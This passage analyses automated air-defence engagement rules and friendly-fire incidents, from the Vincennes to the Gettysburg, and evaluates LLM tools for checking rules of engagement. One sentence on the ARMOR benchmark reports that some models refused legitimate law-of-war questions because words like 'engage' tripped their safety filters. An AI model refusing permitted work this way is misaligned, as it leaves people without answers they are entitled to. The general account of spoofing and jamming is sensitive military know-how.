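Patriot, the US Army's main long-range air defence missile, separates identification from engagement, and its crew can automate either. In manual identification a person labels each track, while in automatic identification the software does so from much the same data. In semi-automatic engagement the system ranks the threats and a person fires, while in automatic engagement the system fires unless somebody stops it. If a crew combines automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement, the operator approves every shot but may be relying on a label that nobody has checked.

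According to CSET, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default on the grounds that a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. John Hawley, a psychologist who began working with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote for the think tank CNAS in 2017 that Patriot was one of the first US tactical systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

In 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, crews chose among modes whose rules designers and testers had written years earlier. Scharre thinks the operators may not have fully understood what the designers intended. Army crews have some choices beyond the mode. The US Army's *FM 44-100-2* describes an air defence command system that operators can configure to classify and correlate tracks automatically, with human intervention if necessary. But choosing whether to automate a step gives crews much less control than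 deciding what counts as a missile would.

Phalanx has the simplest logic of the group and does not use IFF. Its own radar finds objects closing on the ship, and its computer works out whether they could hit the ship and whether their speed falls between a minimum and a maximum. This works fairly well at sea, because few harmless things fly fast and straight at a warship at very close range. The Army's land version protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, and has to operate around helicopters that come and go all day. It also fires shells that destroy themselves in the air, because those that miss would otherwise fall on the base or its neighbours.

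*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy advocacy group ARI, calls for certification before the military awards a contract, so that officials and Congress can examine the design choices. Certification would help most with a system like Patriot, where much of the judgement is in the design. It would not cover the doctrine statements that the captain of an Aegis ship writes afterwards.

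Israel's Iron Dome uses a different kind of rule, based on where a rocket will land. An unguided rocket follows a nearly fixed arc once its motor burns out, so the system can predict its landing point after tracking it by radar for a few seconds. It launches an interceptor only if the rocket threatens an area its operators have chosen to protect. The rocket's purpose hardly matters, and it has no crew whose intentions could be misread. People exercise most of their judgement when they draw the map of protected areas, and the system does not fire at a rocket headed for a farm just outside them. The method suits rockets much better than drones or cruise missiles, which can change course after the computer makes its prediction.

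### One rule and three tracks

The doctrine statements that ships actually use are secret. The rule below is an invention, with invented values, for a ship that expects a missile attack:

```
RULE: CLOSE AIR DEFENCE
Works only while the captain has it switched on
and the firing key is green.

At every radar update, for each track:

1  IF it gives a valid military IFF reply
       label it FRIEND; do not fire

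2  ELSE IF it is inside an open flight corridor
       AND at that corridor's speed and height
       label it ASSUMED HARMLESS; do not fire

3  ELSE IF its speed is over 350 knots
       AND its height is under 10,000 feet
       AND its distance is under 15 nautical miles
       AND its path will pass within 1 nautical mile of the ship
       AND all this has been true for 3 updates in a row
       label it HOSTILE; fire

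4  ELSE
       label it UNKNOWN; alert the operator

If a target stops meeting line 3, stop firing
and abort any missile in flight.
```

Three objects approach the ship. The first is an anti-ship missile. The second is an airliner whose pilots have left their route and descended quickly because the cabin lost pressure. The third is a battle-damaged friendly fighter. Its IFF and radio have failed, and its pilot is flying straight home instead of using the return corridor because the aircraft is short of fuel.

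| | Missile | Airliner | Friendly fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | No reply | Civil code only | No reply |
| In a corridor | No | No | No |
| Speed | 560 knots | 330 knots | 420 knots |
| Height | 30 feet | 9,500 feet | 3,000 feet |
| Distance | 12 miles | 14 miles | 13 miles |
| Predicted pass | Direct hit | 0.5 miles | 0.8 miles |
| Time to reach the ship | 77 seconds | 2 min 33 s | 1 min 51 s |
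| Result | Fire | Alert the operator | Fire |

Under this rule, the ship correctly fires on the missile. It holds fire on the airliner only because the airliner is too slow, as every other condition on line 3 is met. The radar measures speed over the sea, so another 25 knots of tailwind would bring the airliner to 355 knots and the ship would fire. The civil code makes no difference, because whoever wrote the rule did not trust a signal that an enemy could copy.

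The ship fires at the fighter even though every sensor measurement is accurate and the software applies the rule exactly as written.

The captain could fix the rule in several ways, but each would add some risk to the ship. Cutting the firing distance from fifteen miles to five would give the fighter's pilot more than a minute longer to turn away or waggle the wings at a lookout. But the ship would then not engage the missile until it was 32 seconds away, which leaves less time for another shot if the first one misses. A height limit of 500 feet would save both aircraft but let through a missile that dives from above. Sending every track with a civil code to the operator would protect the airliner, but also an attacker using a false code. These choices make the same trade-off as the earlier formula for a doubtful track. A captain who raises the speed limit to 400 knots accepts more risk to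 the ship to reduce the risk to airliners, though neither risk appears in the rule.

### What the numbers leave out

Line 3 is the kind of list that the standing rules avoid, because it uses speed, height and heading as a substitute for intent. How well these indicate intent depends on the traffic. In the middle of an ocean, nearly everything that meets line 3's five conditions is a missile, but in a narrow strait beneath a busy air route, most of what meets them may be aircraft taking people somewhere else.

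The rule also has no step for de-escalation, though the fighter was nearly two minutes away and there was time for a light signal, a flare, or a call to its carrier. A programmer could add a delay for slower tracks, but software cannot easily judge whether a pilot has understood a warning. The rule does not account for a ceasefire signed that morning either, or for a phone call reporting a damaged aircraft on its way back.

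By the time the weapon fires, people have made most of the relevant judgements already:

| Judgement | Who usually makes it | How long before the shot |
|---|---|---|
| How radar data turn into a class such as "ballistic missile" | Designers and testers | Years |
| ROE for the theatre | Senior commanders and their staffs | Days to months |
| Flight corridors and zones | Airspace staff | Hours to days |
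| Weapons control status | Air defence commander or a delegate | Minutes to days |
| Content of a ship's doctrine statements | Captain and crew | Days to months |
| Switching the doctrine on | Captain, or an officer with written authority | Minutes to hours |
| Turning the firing key, or halting the engagement | Officer on watch | Seconds |

A rule written early can be written calmly and reviewed by a lawyer before the ship sails. The crew can also test it on a month of recorded air traffic, with the key at red, and count the airliners it would have shot at. A captain's split-second judgment can't be tested this way. But the test helps only with traffic like last month's, and a damaged fighter flying home outside its corridor may not appear in any recording.

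### Arkin's ethical governor

Researchers have tried to put more of the ROE into software than a few limits on speed and height. The earliest well-known attempt is the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and his colleagues built in 2009. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) says it is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning. The governor is a separate module between a robot's decision software and its weapons, and it can block a shot the robot has chosen.

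It stores rules of two types, prohibitions and obligations. The laws of war and the standing ROE go into a long-term memory as prohibitions, and changing the laws of war there requires permission from two people. The ROE for a particular mission go into a short-term memory. The robot may use lethal force only if

no active prohibition applies, **and** at least one active obligation does.

The software then searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least collateral damage while still destroying the target.

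Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in a simulation of an armed drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because of a rule protecting cultural property. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The rules obliged the drone to attack convoys, and the governor found a release point for a bomb that spared both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi. Both scenarios were staged, and the weapon effects and acceptable levels of damage were hypothetical. They show that the governor's logic runs, but not how often its decisions would be right.

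The governor is stricter than the standing rules because it requires an obligation to use force, while the standing rules let a commander use any lawful weapon that nobody has restricted. This difference would nearly disappear for a ship's defensive gun, because the duty to defend the unit always creates an obligation. Only the prohibitions and a threshold for how certain the robot must be about what it sees would then limit when the gun fires. Operators set that threshold before the mission, and Arkin's team assumed that sensors would eventually identify targets accurately enough to meet it.

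Critics have focused on this assumption. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the crucial question is how anyone can ensure that a robot with a governor classifies the situation correctly. In the example above, a robot whose governor had a perfect rule against shooting at friends would still have shot at the fighter if its sensors had labelled it hostile. Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots* reported that it was unclear when, "if ever", the Pentagon intended to use the system. Arkin later rebuilt the governor to monitor conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

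### Checking a mission before it starts

Later work has moved much of the checking to the planning stage. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) represent an uncrewed vehicle's mission as a flow chart of goals. Each goal has up to three exits: it succeeds, it fails permanently, or the vehicle detects that continuing would break a constraint. The last exit leads to a different goal, such as consulting a human commander before using lethal force.

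The team, from the US Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon, translates the chart into a formal language so that software can prove, for example, that the vehicle violates no constraint on any path through the mission. The team also built a simulator for testing missions. The work grew out of two decades of experiments, including sea trials of underwater robots.

Such a proof holds only if the vehicle can identify an approaching violation. The model records this ability as a simple property, and Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume it. If the vehicle notices the hospital, the proof guarantees that it will obey the rule about hospitals. The proof can still catch a contradictory or incomplete order before launch. A navy could check its doctrine statements in the same way, for example to find a track that the ship should treat as neutral under one statement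 and shoot under another. Allies might have even more use for such checks because they read hostile intent so differently, and Santos, de la Fuente Martin and colleagues (2015) proposed something similar for coalitions in *Representing multi-national rules of engagement using ontologies and rules as constraints*.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) goes further and proposes turning the ROE, the commander's intent and each mission plan into legal documents that a machine can execute. A legal officer would review each document, and a registry would tie it to a particular autonomous system and the exact version of its software. The paper's worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and it leaves lethal weapons for a later paper. Tying the documents to a software version is a good idea for any automated defence, because an update can change how a weapon classifies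 tracks while its written rules stay the same. The paper also promises that the commander's judgement will apply to each engagement "at the speed of the system", but the commander would have made that judgement earlier, as with an Aegis doctrine statement.

### Language models that check the rules

Large language models can process ROE in ordinary English, so nobody has to translate the rules into logic first. Drinkall (2025) argues in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that the debate about autonomous weapons risks overlooking the spread of these models into military decision-making, whether they advise people, suggest courses of action or act by themselves.

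*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones and ground robots. When a command arrives, the software retrieves the three written rules worded most like the command. One such rule requires guards to verify the identity of a vehicle's occupants before escalating. A language model drafts a plan, and a "judge" model checks it against the rules before the robots carry it out.

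The researchers gave four small open models the same ten commands. One command, to send everything to the east gate at once, conflicted with a rule that every gate must stay covered. The smallest model, Gemma-2B, succeeded on all ten. Qwen-2.5-7B failed every command in the categories for unknown vehicles, simultaneous events and rule violations. With only ten commands, each failure lowered a model's score by ten percentage points.

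The judge was also the same model as the planner with different instructions, so it was not fully independent and might miss the planner's mistakes. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the success rate was 80% by the judge's overall assessment and 70% under a strict reading of the rules. Retrieval adds another risk, because the model receives only three rules, and a relevant rule that shares few words with the command may not be among them.

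The system took an average of 4.2 to 6.8 seconds from command to confirmed completion on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. That is fast enough for a checkpoint, but in 4.2 seconds the missile in the earlier example would travel about 1.2 kilometres, most of the Phalanx's effective range. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, but language models will probably always be poorly suited to last-ditch guns.

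Knowledge of the rules seems to be a smaller problem. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 519 multiple-choice questions based on US texts on the law of war, ROE and military ethics, including a category on weapons control status. One question asks what proportionality allows in self-defence, and the right answer is almost word for word the text of the standing rules. The models listed averaged between 81% and 95%, compared with about 33% for guessing among three options. They did worst where they had to weigh values or resolve an ambiguity. A few refused to answer some questions, including ones on weapons control status, apparently because words like "engage" triggered their safety filters.

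Most of those models were well behind the best available by late 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the benchmark's questions state the facts, and a watch officer's difficulty is usually that the facts are unknown. Johns and colleagues say their benchmark does not cover sensor uncertainty or enemy deception, and that a high score is not evidence that a model is ready for autonomous use.

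A language model might be more useful days before an engagement than during one. It could compare a captain's draft doctrine statements with the ROE in force and point out that the airliner in the example is safe by only 20 knots. The crew would then have plenty of time to check its output. Neither the checkpoint experiment nor the benchmark tested that use.

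## Sensor faults and misread tracks

In the invented example above, a ship shot down a friendly fighter even though its radar was accurate and its software followed the rule exactly. Real defences have failed in that way and in several others. A sensor can report the wrong position or speed. Software can misclassify a correctly measured object. IFF can fail, either in the aircraft or in the unit that queries it. Another unit may know what the object is but have no working link to report it, and people can misread a screen that shows correct information. Most of the cases below combine two or three of these failures.

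### A Tornado that looked like a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base, killing both crew members. The Patriot crew's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on a radar's emissions, so a Patriot crew has to treat one as aimed at them.

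The radar had measured the Tornado accurately, but the software gave it the wrong label. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

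The battery queried the track and got no IFF reply. The software had already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying the object as a missile, so it was not new evidence, though the crew could easily have taken it as confirmation of the label.

The Tornado did not answer IFF queries because its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no problem. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. The crew had a procedure for flying home without a working transponder, but they could use it only if they knew about the fault. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.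 The board faulted the battery for this, though the codes would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

The crew had about one minute to decide. They were watching up to 50 tracks, FlightGlobal reported, and had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the machine fired by itself. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

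US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and it blamed the transponder for the misidentification. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes because they were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a mislabelled friendly aircraft.

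The two accounts are compatible, since a working transponder would have prevented the shot. But transponders will sometimes fail, and a defence that treats a descending aircraft with no transponder signal as a missile can shoot it down because of an ordinary fault. The British account is more useful because it identifies parts of the defence that someone could change.

### The F/A-18 and 41,000 sorties

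On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook his aircraft for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Their agreement was weaker corroboration than three independent identifications would have been, because the batteries used the same kind of radar and software, and the command centre probably relied on data from the batteries.

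This time the label was a tactical ballistic missile, which Patriot was in Iraq to shoot down. The rules would have allowed fire at a real one, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, and that the public summary did not say how. In *Army of None*, Scharre writes that interference between radars may have produced a false missile track, and that when an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", a battery in automatic mode fired. If he is right, the officer meant to prepare for a shot but in effect ordered one, and automation would then have played a larger part in White's death than in the Tornado case, where the crew launched the missile themselves.

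The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It cautioned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes, but it identified three weaknesses. Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar planes did not share and match their tracks nearly as well as people assumed. Patriot's operating protocol was also "largely automatic", and operators were trained to trust the software.

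The protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but most of the air traffic in this war was friendly. In thirty days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. If each sortie had passed each of the roughly 60 Patriot fire units once, there would have been 2.46 million encounters, and two mistaken shootdowns would be an error rate of less than one in a million. The real rate was probably higher, since most aircraft never went near most batteries. But even if the chance of error in each encounter were one in a million, there would be an 86% chance of at least one error in two million encounters.

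The same record looks much worse when mistakes are measured as a share of engagements. The board describes eleven engagements, nine of missiles and two of friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five was a mistake. The earlier table of alarms shows the same effect.

The coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft had to be friendly. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that if Patriot could not tell an aircraft from a missile, the crews needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". The Defense Science Board notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but even a ban on shooting at aircraft doesn't help when the screen shows an aircraft as a missile.

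A US fighter pilot made the reverse mistake and fired on a Patriot battery, believing it to be an enemy missile site, but nobody died.

### Flight 752 and a radar that faced the wrong way

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died. Hours earlier Iran had launched ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation.

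Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the unit's crew had not realigned the radar with north after a recent move, so every bearing on the screen was wrong by about 105 degrees. An error that large displaces an object at distance r by 2r × sin(52.5°), or about 1.6r, so an airliner ten miles away would appear about sixteen miles from its true position.

The error was large but left most of the data correct, because rotating the whole picture around the radar does not change an object's distance, height or speed, or how close its path will come to the unit. Every condition in line 3 of the invented rule would have been evaluated correctly. Only a comparison with a map would have gone wrong, because the airliner no longer appeared to be coming from the direction of Tehran's international airport. The missiles could still hit because the radar was mounted on the launcher, so both were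 misaligned by the same angle.

The operator judged the object to be a threat and called the coordination centre, but the message did not get through. According to the investigators, the procedure forbade firing without an order from the centre, and the operator fired anyway. Of the cases here, this is the clearest in which the written rules prohibited the shot. The airliner's transponder was working, and air traffic controllers knew what the aircraft was.

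The bad measurement explains why the airliner appeared in a strange place, but not why the operator took it for an attacker or why the control tower's information never reached the launcher. The explanation also relies on the account of Iran, whose forces shot the airliner down. A Canadian forensic team later found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, but judged Iran's account to be misleading and superficial.

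### Two accidents with the same gun

People often cite two accidents with the Phalanx gun as examples of a machine running out of control. Only one of them comes close.

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired an anti-ship missile at the American battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, and a British destroyer shot the missile down. The frigate USS Jarrett was two or three miles away with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. According to a later Pentagon report on depleted uranium, which the gun's shells contained, the Phalanx fixed on the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the Missouri but injured no one.

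The gun selected the chaff by itself, so automation was the direct cause. It is unclear why the chaff qualified as a target, since it drifts with the wind and Phalanx is supposed to ignore slow objects. The frigate's captain surely had the authority to use automatic mode, because a real attack was under way. The human share of the blame is for using that mode with a friendly ship within range, since the gun did not account for what lay beyond its target.

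The other accident happened in June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific. An American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri when the ship's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead of the target and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 had left its engagement area.

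In this case, a person started the firing at the wrong moment, and the gun then engaged the aircraft instead of the towed target. This was a known limitation of the gun, which has no IFF and would treat the two in much the same way. The gun was not being fired in self-defence, and the rules that failed were the exercise's safety rules, which depended on an officer's timing.

### What the *Vincennes* crew saw

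The cruiser USS Vincennes had the most advanced air defence system in the US Navy when it shot down Iran Air flight 655 on 3 July 1988. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American investigation, concluded that the system had worked as designed.

The Airbus had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used, on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The ship's recordings show that the airliner climbed steadily inside its airway and sent the correct civil code. But the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew came to believe that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them.

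The belief that the airliner was an F-14 seems to have started when an operator checking the new track reported a military IFF code associated with F-14s. Fogarty's team thought he had left his equipment pointed at the airport for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, and so had probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft there. Someone then called out a possible F-14. The airline timetable did not correct the mistake because the flight had left 27 minutes late.

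After that, sailors made reports that fit an attack. One called out that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, when it was near 12,000 feet and climbing. The main displays showed the track's position but not its altitude. The crew had to read the altitude as a number on a smaller screen, which did not indicate whether it was rising or falling. Fogarty suggested that stress and an "unconscious distortion of data" had played a major part.

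Later analysts have also suggested that a reused track number may have misled the crew. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers, and the system merged the tracks and kept one number. The discarded number then went to a distant aircraft that was descending. If someone on the Vincennes asked about the old number, they would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. This explanation is plausible, but it can't account for everything the crew misreported.

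The crew warned the aircraft about ten times. Most of the calls went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive, and those on the civil distress frequency did not identify the flight in a way its pilots would have recognised. The captain, Will Rogers, held fire for several minutes before turning the firing key, and the missiles killed all 290 people on board.

Rogers heard that an F-14 was diving at his ship and ignoring warnings, fourteen months after the attack on the *Stark*. On those facts, the rules permitted him to fire. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed. But the facts "known" to the ship also included the accurate data in its computer. The captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides* had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat, partly because it was showing no attack radar.

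Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. The case is awkward for anyone who expects a human in the loop to correct the machine, because the crew overruled correct data without noticing.

### The *Gettysburg*

Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first crew ejected just before the missile reached their jet. The second crew watched a missile pass one or two plane-lengths behind them. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

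The cruiser's crew thought they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles. The carrier had launched strikes on the Houthis in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had answered with drones and missiles sooner than the Navy expected. A jet about to land on a carrier flies low and straight towards the ship its escorts are protecting, as a missile does. The Tornado was also descending to land. Friendly aircraft look most like attackers at the end of a flight, when they are close to the defences and short of fuel.

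Several of the cruiser's sources of information were failing at once. According to Navy investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, its IFF had frequent faults, including out-of-date replies and replies that did not match tracks. Link 16, the data link over which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that night. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had problems of its own. The watch did not know the IFF was not working. They also believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and somebody had tagged the two jets as "unknown".

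According to the public account, a person decided to fire, and the launch was not automatic. The investigators judged that decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain. The standing rules set a similar test, so the shot probably failed that test too, although the rules would have allowed fire at a real cruise missile. But the finding is not formally a ruling on the ROE, and the Navy redacted many of the conclusions.

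Task & Purpose quotes the finding that watchstanders across the carrier group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group.

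*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) lists the causes of the shootdown as too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" and poor cohesion. That summary does not mention IFF, Link 16 or software. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis since the shootdown. If other ships had the same fault, better teamwork on the Gettysburg would have addressed only part of the danger.

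### Friendly fire in the war with Iran

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". All six crew members survived.

Within days, reports pointed to a piloted Kuwaiti F/A-18, not the missile battery many readers had assumed. The pilot had apparently fired three missiles and hit three jets. According to TWZ (2026), this fitted the damage and the crews' survival, which suggested small warheads striking from behind. Neither the investigation's findings nor Kuwait's rules of engagement are public, so outsiders cannot tell what the pilot saw or was allowed to do. If the reports are right, automation had little to do with the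 worst friendly-fire incident of the air war.

The same seems true of an American F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports Central Command's preliminary finding that another US aircraft had targeted the fighter. The pilot ejected and is in good condition.

The Pentagon has dropped the term "friendly fire". *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports its spokesman as saying that "Incorrect Targeting" would describe friendly units engaging US or allied forces. The new term would fit the downing of an airliner equally well, but its definition does not cover civilians.

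### Which failures led to which shots

| Case | Main failure | Contributing failures | What fired | Did the written rules permit the shot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, Vincennes, 1988 | Human misreading | IFF reply from another aircraft; possibly mixed-up track numbers | Captain's order | Yes, on what the captain was told |
| USS Missouri, 1991 | Wrong classification | Friendly ship within range | Gun in automatic mode | Probably |
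| A-6, Yugiri, 1996 | Gun locked on the wrong object | Order to fire came too early | Gun, after an officer's order | Exercise, not self-defence |
| Tornado, 2003 | Wrong classification | Failed IFF; poor sharing of tracks | Crew, trusting the label | Yes |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Wrong classification | Possibly a false track; poor sharing | Battery in automatic mode, by Scharre's account | Unclear; soldiers broke launch procedures |
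| Flight 752, 2020 | Bad measurement | Failed communications; human misreading | Operator | No |
| F/A-18s, Gettysburg, 2024 | Failed IFF and poor sharing | Human misreading; little joint training | Captain's order | Probably not |
| F-15Es, Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Drones and missiles in the air | Pilot, reportedly | Not public |

Choosing the "main" failure is partly a matter of judgement. Central Command would put the Tornado case under failed IFF, and the Gettysburg case would go under training based on the Navy's announcement.

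Wrong classification is the most common main failure in the table, while bad measurement is the main failure only for flight 752. Radars usually locate objects correctly, and the errors start when software or a person decides what the object is. Nearly all the cases in which an aircraft was lost involved poor sharing of information. Somebody nearby, whether an air traffic controller, the captain of another ship or a headquarters with better information, usually had the fact that would have prevented the shot.

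The rules did little to stop these mistakes. They clearly prohibited only the shot at flight 752, and the operator ignored them. In the Tornado case the crew believed they were firing at a missile, and in the Vincennes case at a fighter, and the rules permitted fire at both. Stricter wording would have helped only if it had required better evidence of what the target was.

### Successes and near misses

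A list of mistaken shootdowns is a poor sample for judging automated defences, because it leaves out every time they worked. None of the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged in 2003 caused any damage or deaths. Patriot did not engage another six because of where they were predicted to land, a Central Command spokesperson told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). The Houthis had tried to attack Navy ships in the Red Sea more than 200 times in the fourteen months before the Gettysburg's mistake.

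Successes are also harder to verify than the loss of a friendly jet, which leaves wreckage. An interceptor can explode near a missile without stopping it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that Patriot had defeated most of the Iraqi Scuds it engaged, but congressional auditors found strong evidence of a kill in only about 9% of the engagements. The Defense Science Board was more careful in assessing the nine intercepts of 2003. It declared eight successful because enough other sensors had observed them, and called the ninth a probable success.

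Attacks that defences miss do get counted when they kill people. On 1 March 2026, the day before the F-15Es went down, an Iranian jet-powered drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba, also in Kuwait. Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026) reports that an Army investigation found the drone had evaded the defences. Within about a day, forces defending Kuwait failed to stop a real attacker and shot down three friendly jets. A general order to fire sooner might have helped against the drone, if anyone had seen it in time, but would have put more friendly jets at risk.

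Almost nobody publishes figures on how often crews doubt an alarm and rightly hold fire. The British board thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and other Patriot crews may well have waited and realised that a reported missile was an aircraft. Without a count of those cases, nobody can say whether the crew that fired was unusually hasty or only unlucky, or how often crews catch the software's errors.

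The count of disasters depends on what governments admit. On 9 March 2026, an explosion in Bahrain injured 32 people and damaged homes. Bahrain and the United States blamed an Iranian drone. Researchers then compared video, satellite images and the pattern of damage, and argued in Arms Control Wonk's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* that a Patriot interceptor, probably from an American battery, was the likelier cause. Bahrain acknowledged that a Patriot missile was involved only after Reuters asked about it, according to the agency's report in The Jerusalem Post.

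## Spoofed signals and deliberate provocation

Nobody is known to have planned any of the mistaken shots, from the *Vincennes* case to the *Gettysburg* case, but an opponent who studies them can try to cause the same errors deliberately by spoofing or jamming. Spoofing sends false signals so that a sensor or receiver reports something untrue, while jamming drowns the real signal in noise. Crews usually notice jamming because a receiver that loses its signal tends to show a warning, but a spoofed receiver may appear to be working normally.

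| False or missing signal | What it corrupts | A possible wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite-navigation position | Where things are on the map | An airliner has left its corridor |
| False ship-tracking report | Which ships are present | A warship has crossed a border |
| Decoy or false radar echo | Whether there is a target, and how many | Thirty missiles are coming, when there are ten |
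| Imitated IFF reply | Identity | An attacker is a friend or an airliner |
| Blocked IFF reply | Identity | A friend is unknown |
| Appearance altered to fool a classifier | Type of object | An attack drone is a bird |

### False positions

GPS and other satellite-navigation receivers calculate their position from very faint signals, so a stronger transmitter on the ground or on a ship can drown out or imitate those signals.

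A false position has a limited effect on a ship's defences because radar measures objects relative to the ship. Only comparisons with a map go wrong, as with the misaligned radar that tracked flight 752. If the ship's position were wrong by five nautical miles, an airliner on the centre line of a ten-mile-wide corridor could appear to be at the edge. Warships also carry inertial navigation, which tracks the ship's motion without outside signals, so a sudden jump in the reported position should be obvious.

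False positions are probably more dangerous for friendly aircraft that report their positions over a data link. If an aircraft's receiver gives the wrong position, the operator sees its report in one place and its radar echo in another, so the echo doesn't match any friendly aircraft's reported position.

Interference of this kind is now routine in two regions where air defences are on alert. In the Gulf, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills* (Harding, 2026) reports that jamming affects up to 1,000 ships a day near the Strait of Hormuz and that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation. Around the Baltic, the Swedish Transport Agency received 55 reports of interference from aircraft in 2023 and 733 in the first eight months of 2025. *Zła pozycja hulajnogi czy dostawcy jedzenia?* (Interia Biznes, 2026) counts 90 hours of disruption in Polish Pomerania in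 July 2026, about an eighth of the month. That November, 140 airliners lost GPS over the North Sea within 19 minutes, according to *140 flyg tappade GPS över Nordsjön* (Wallenrud, 2026). *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that a Finnair flight approaching Kuopio had to break off and climb before landing from another direction.

### Warships that were somewhere else

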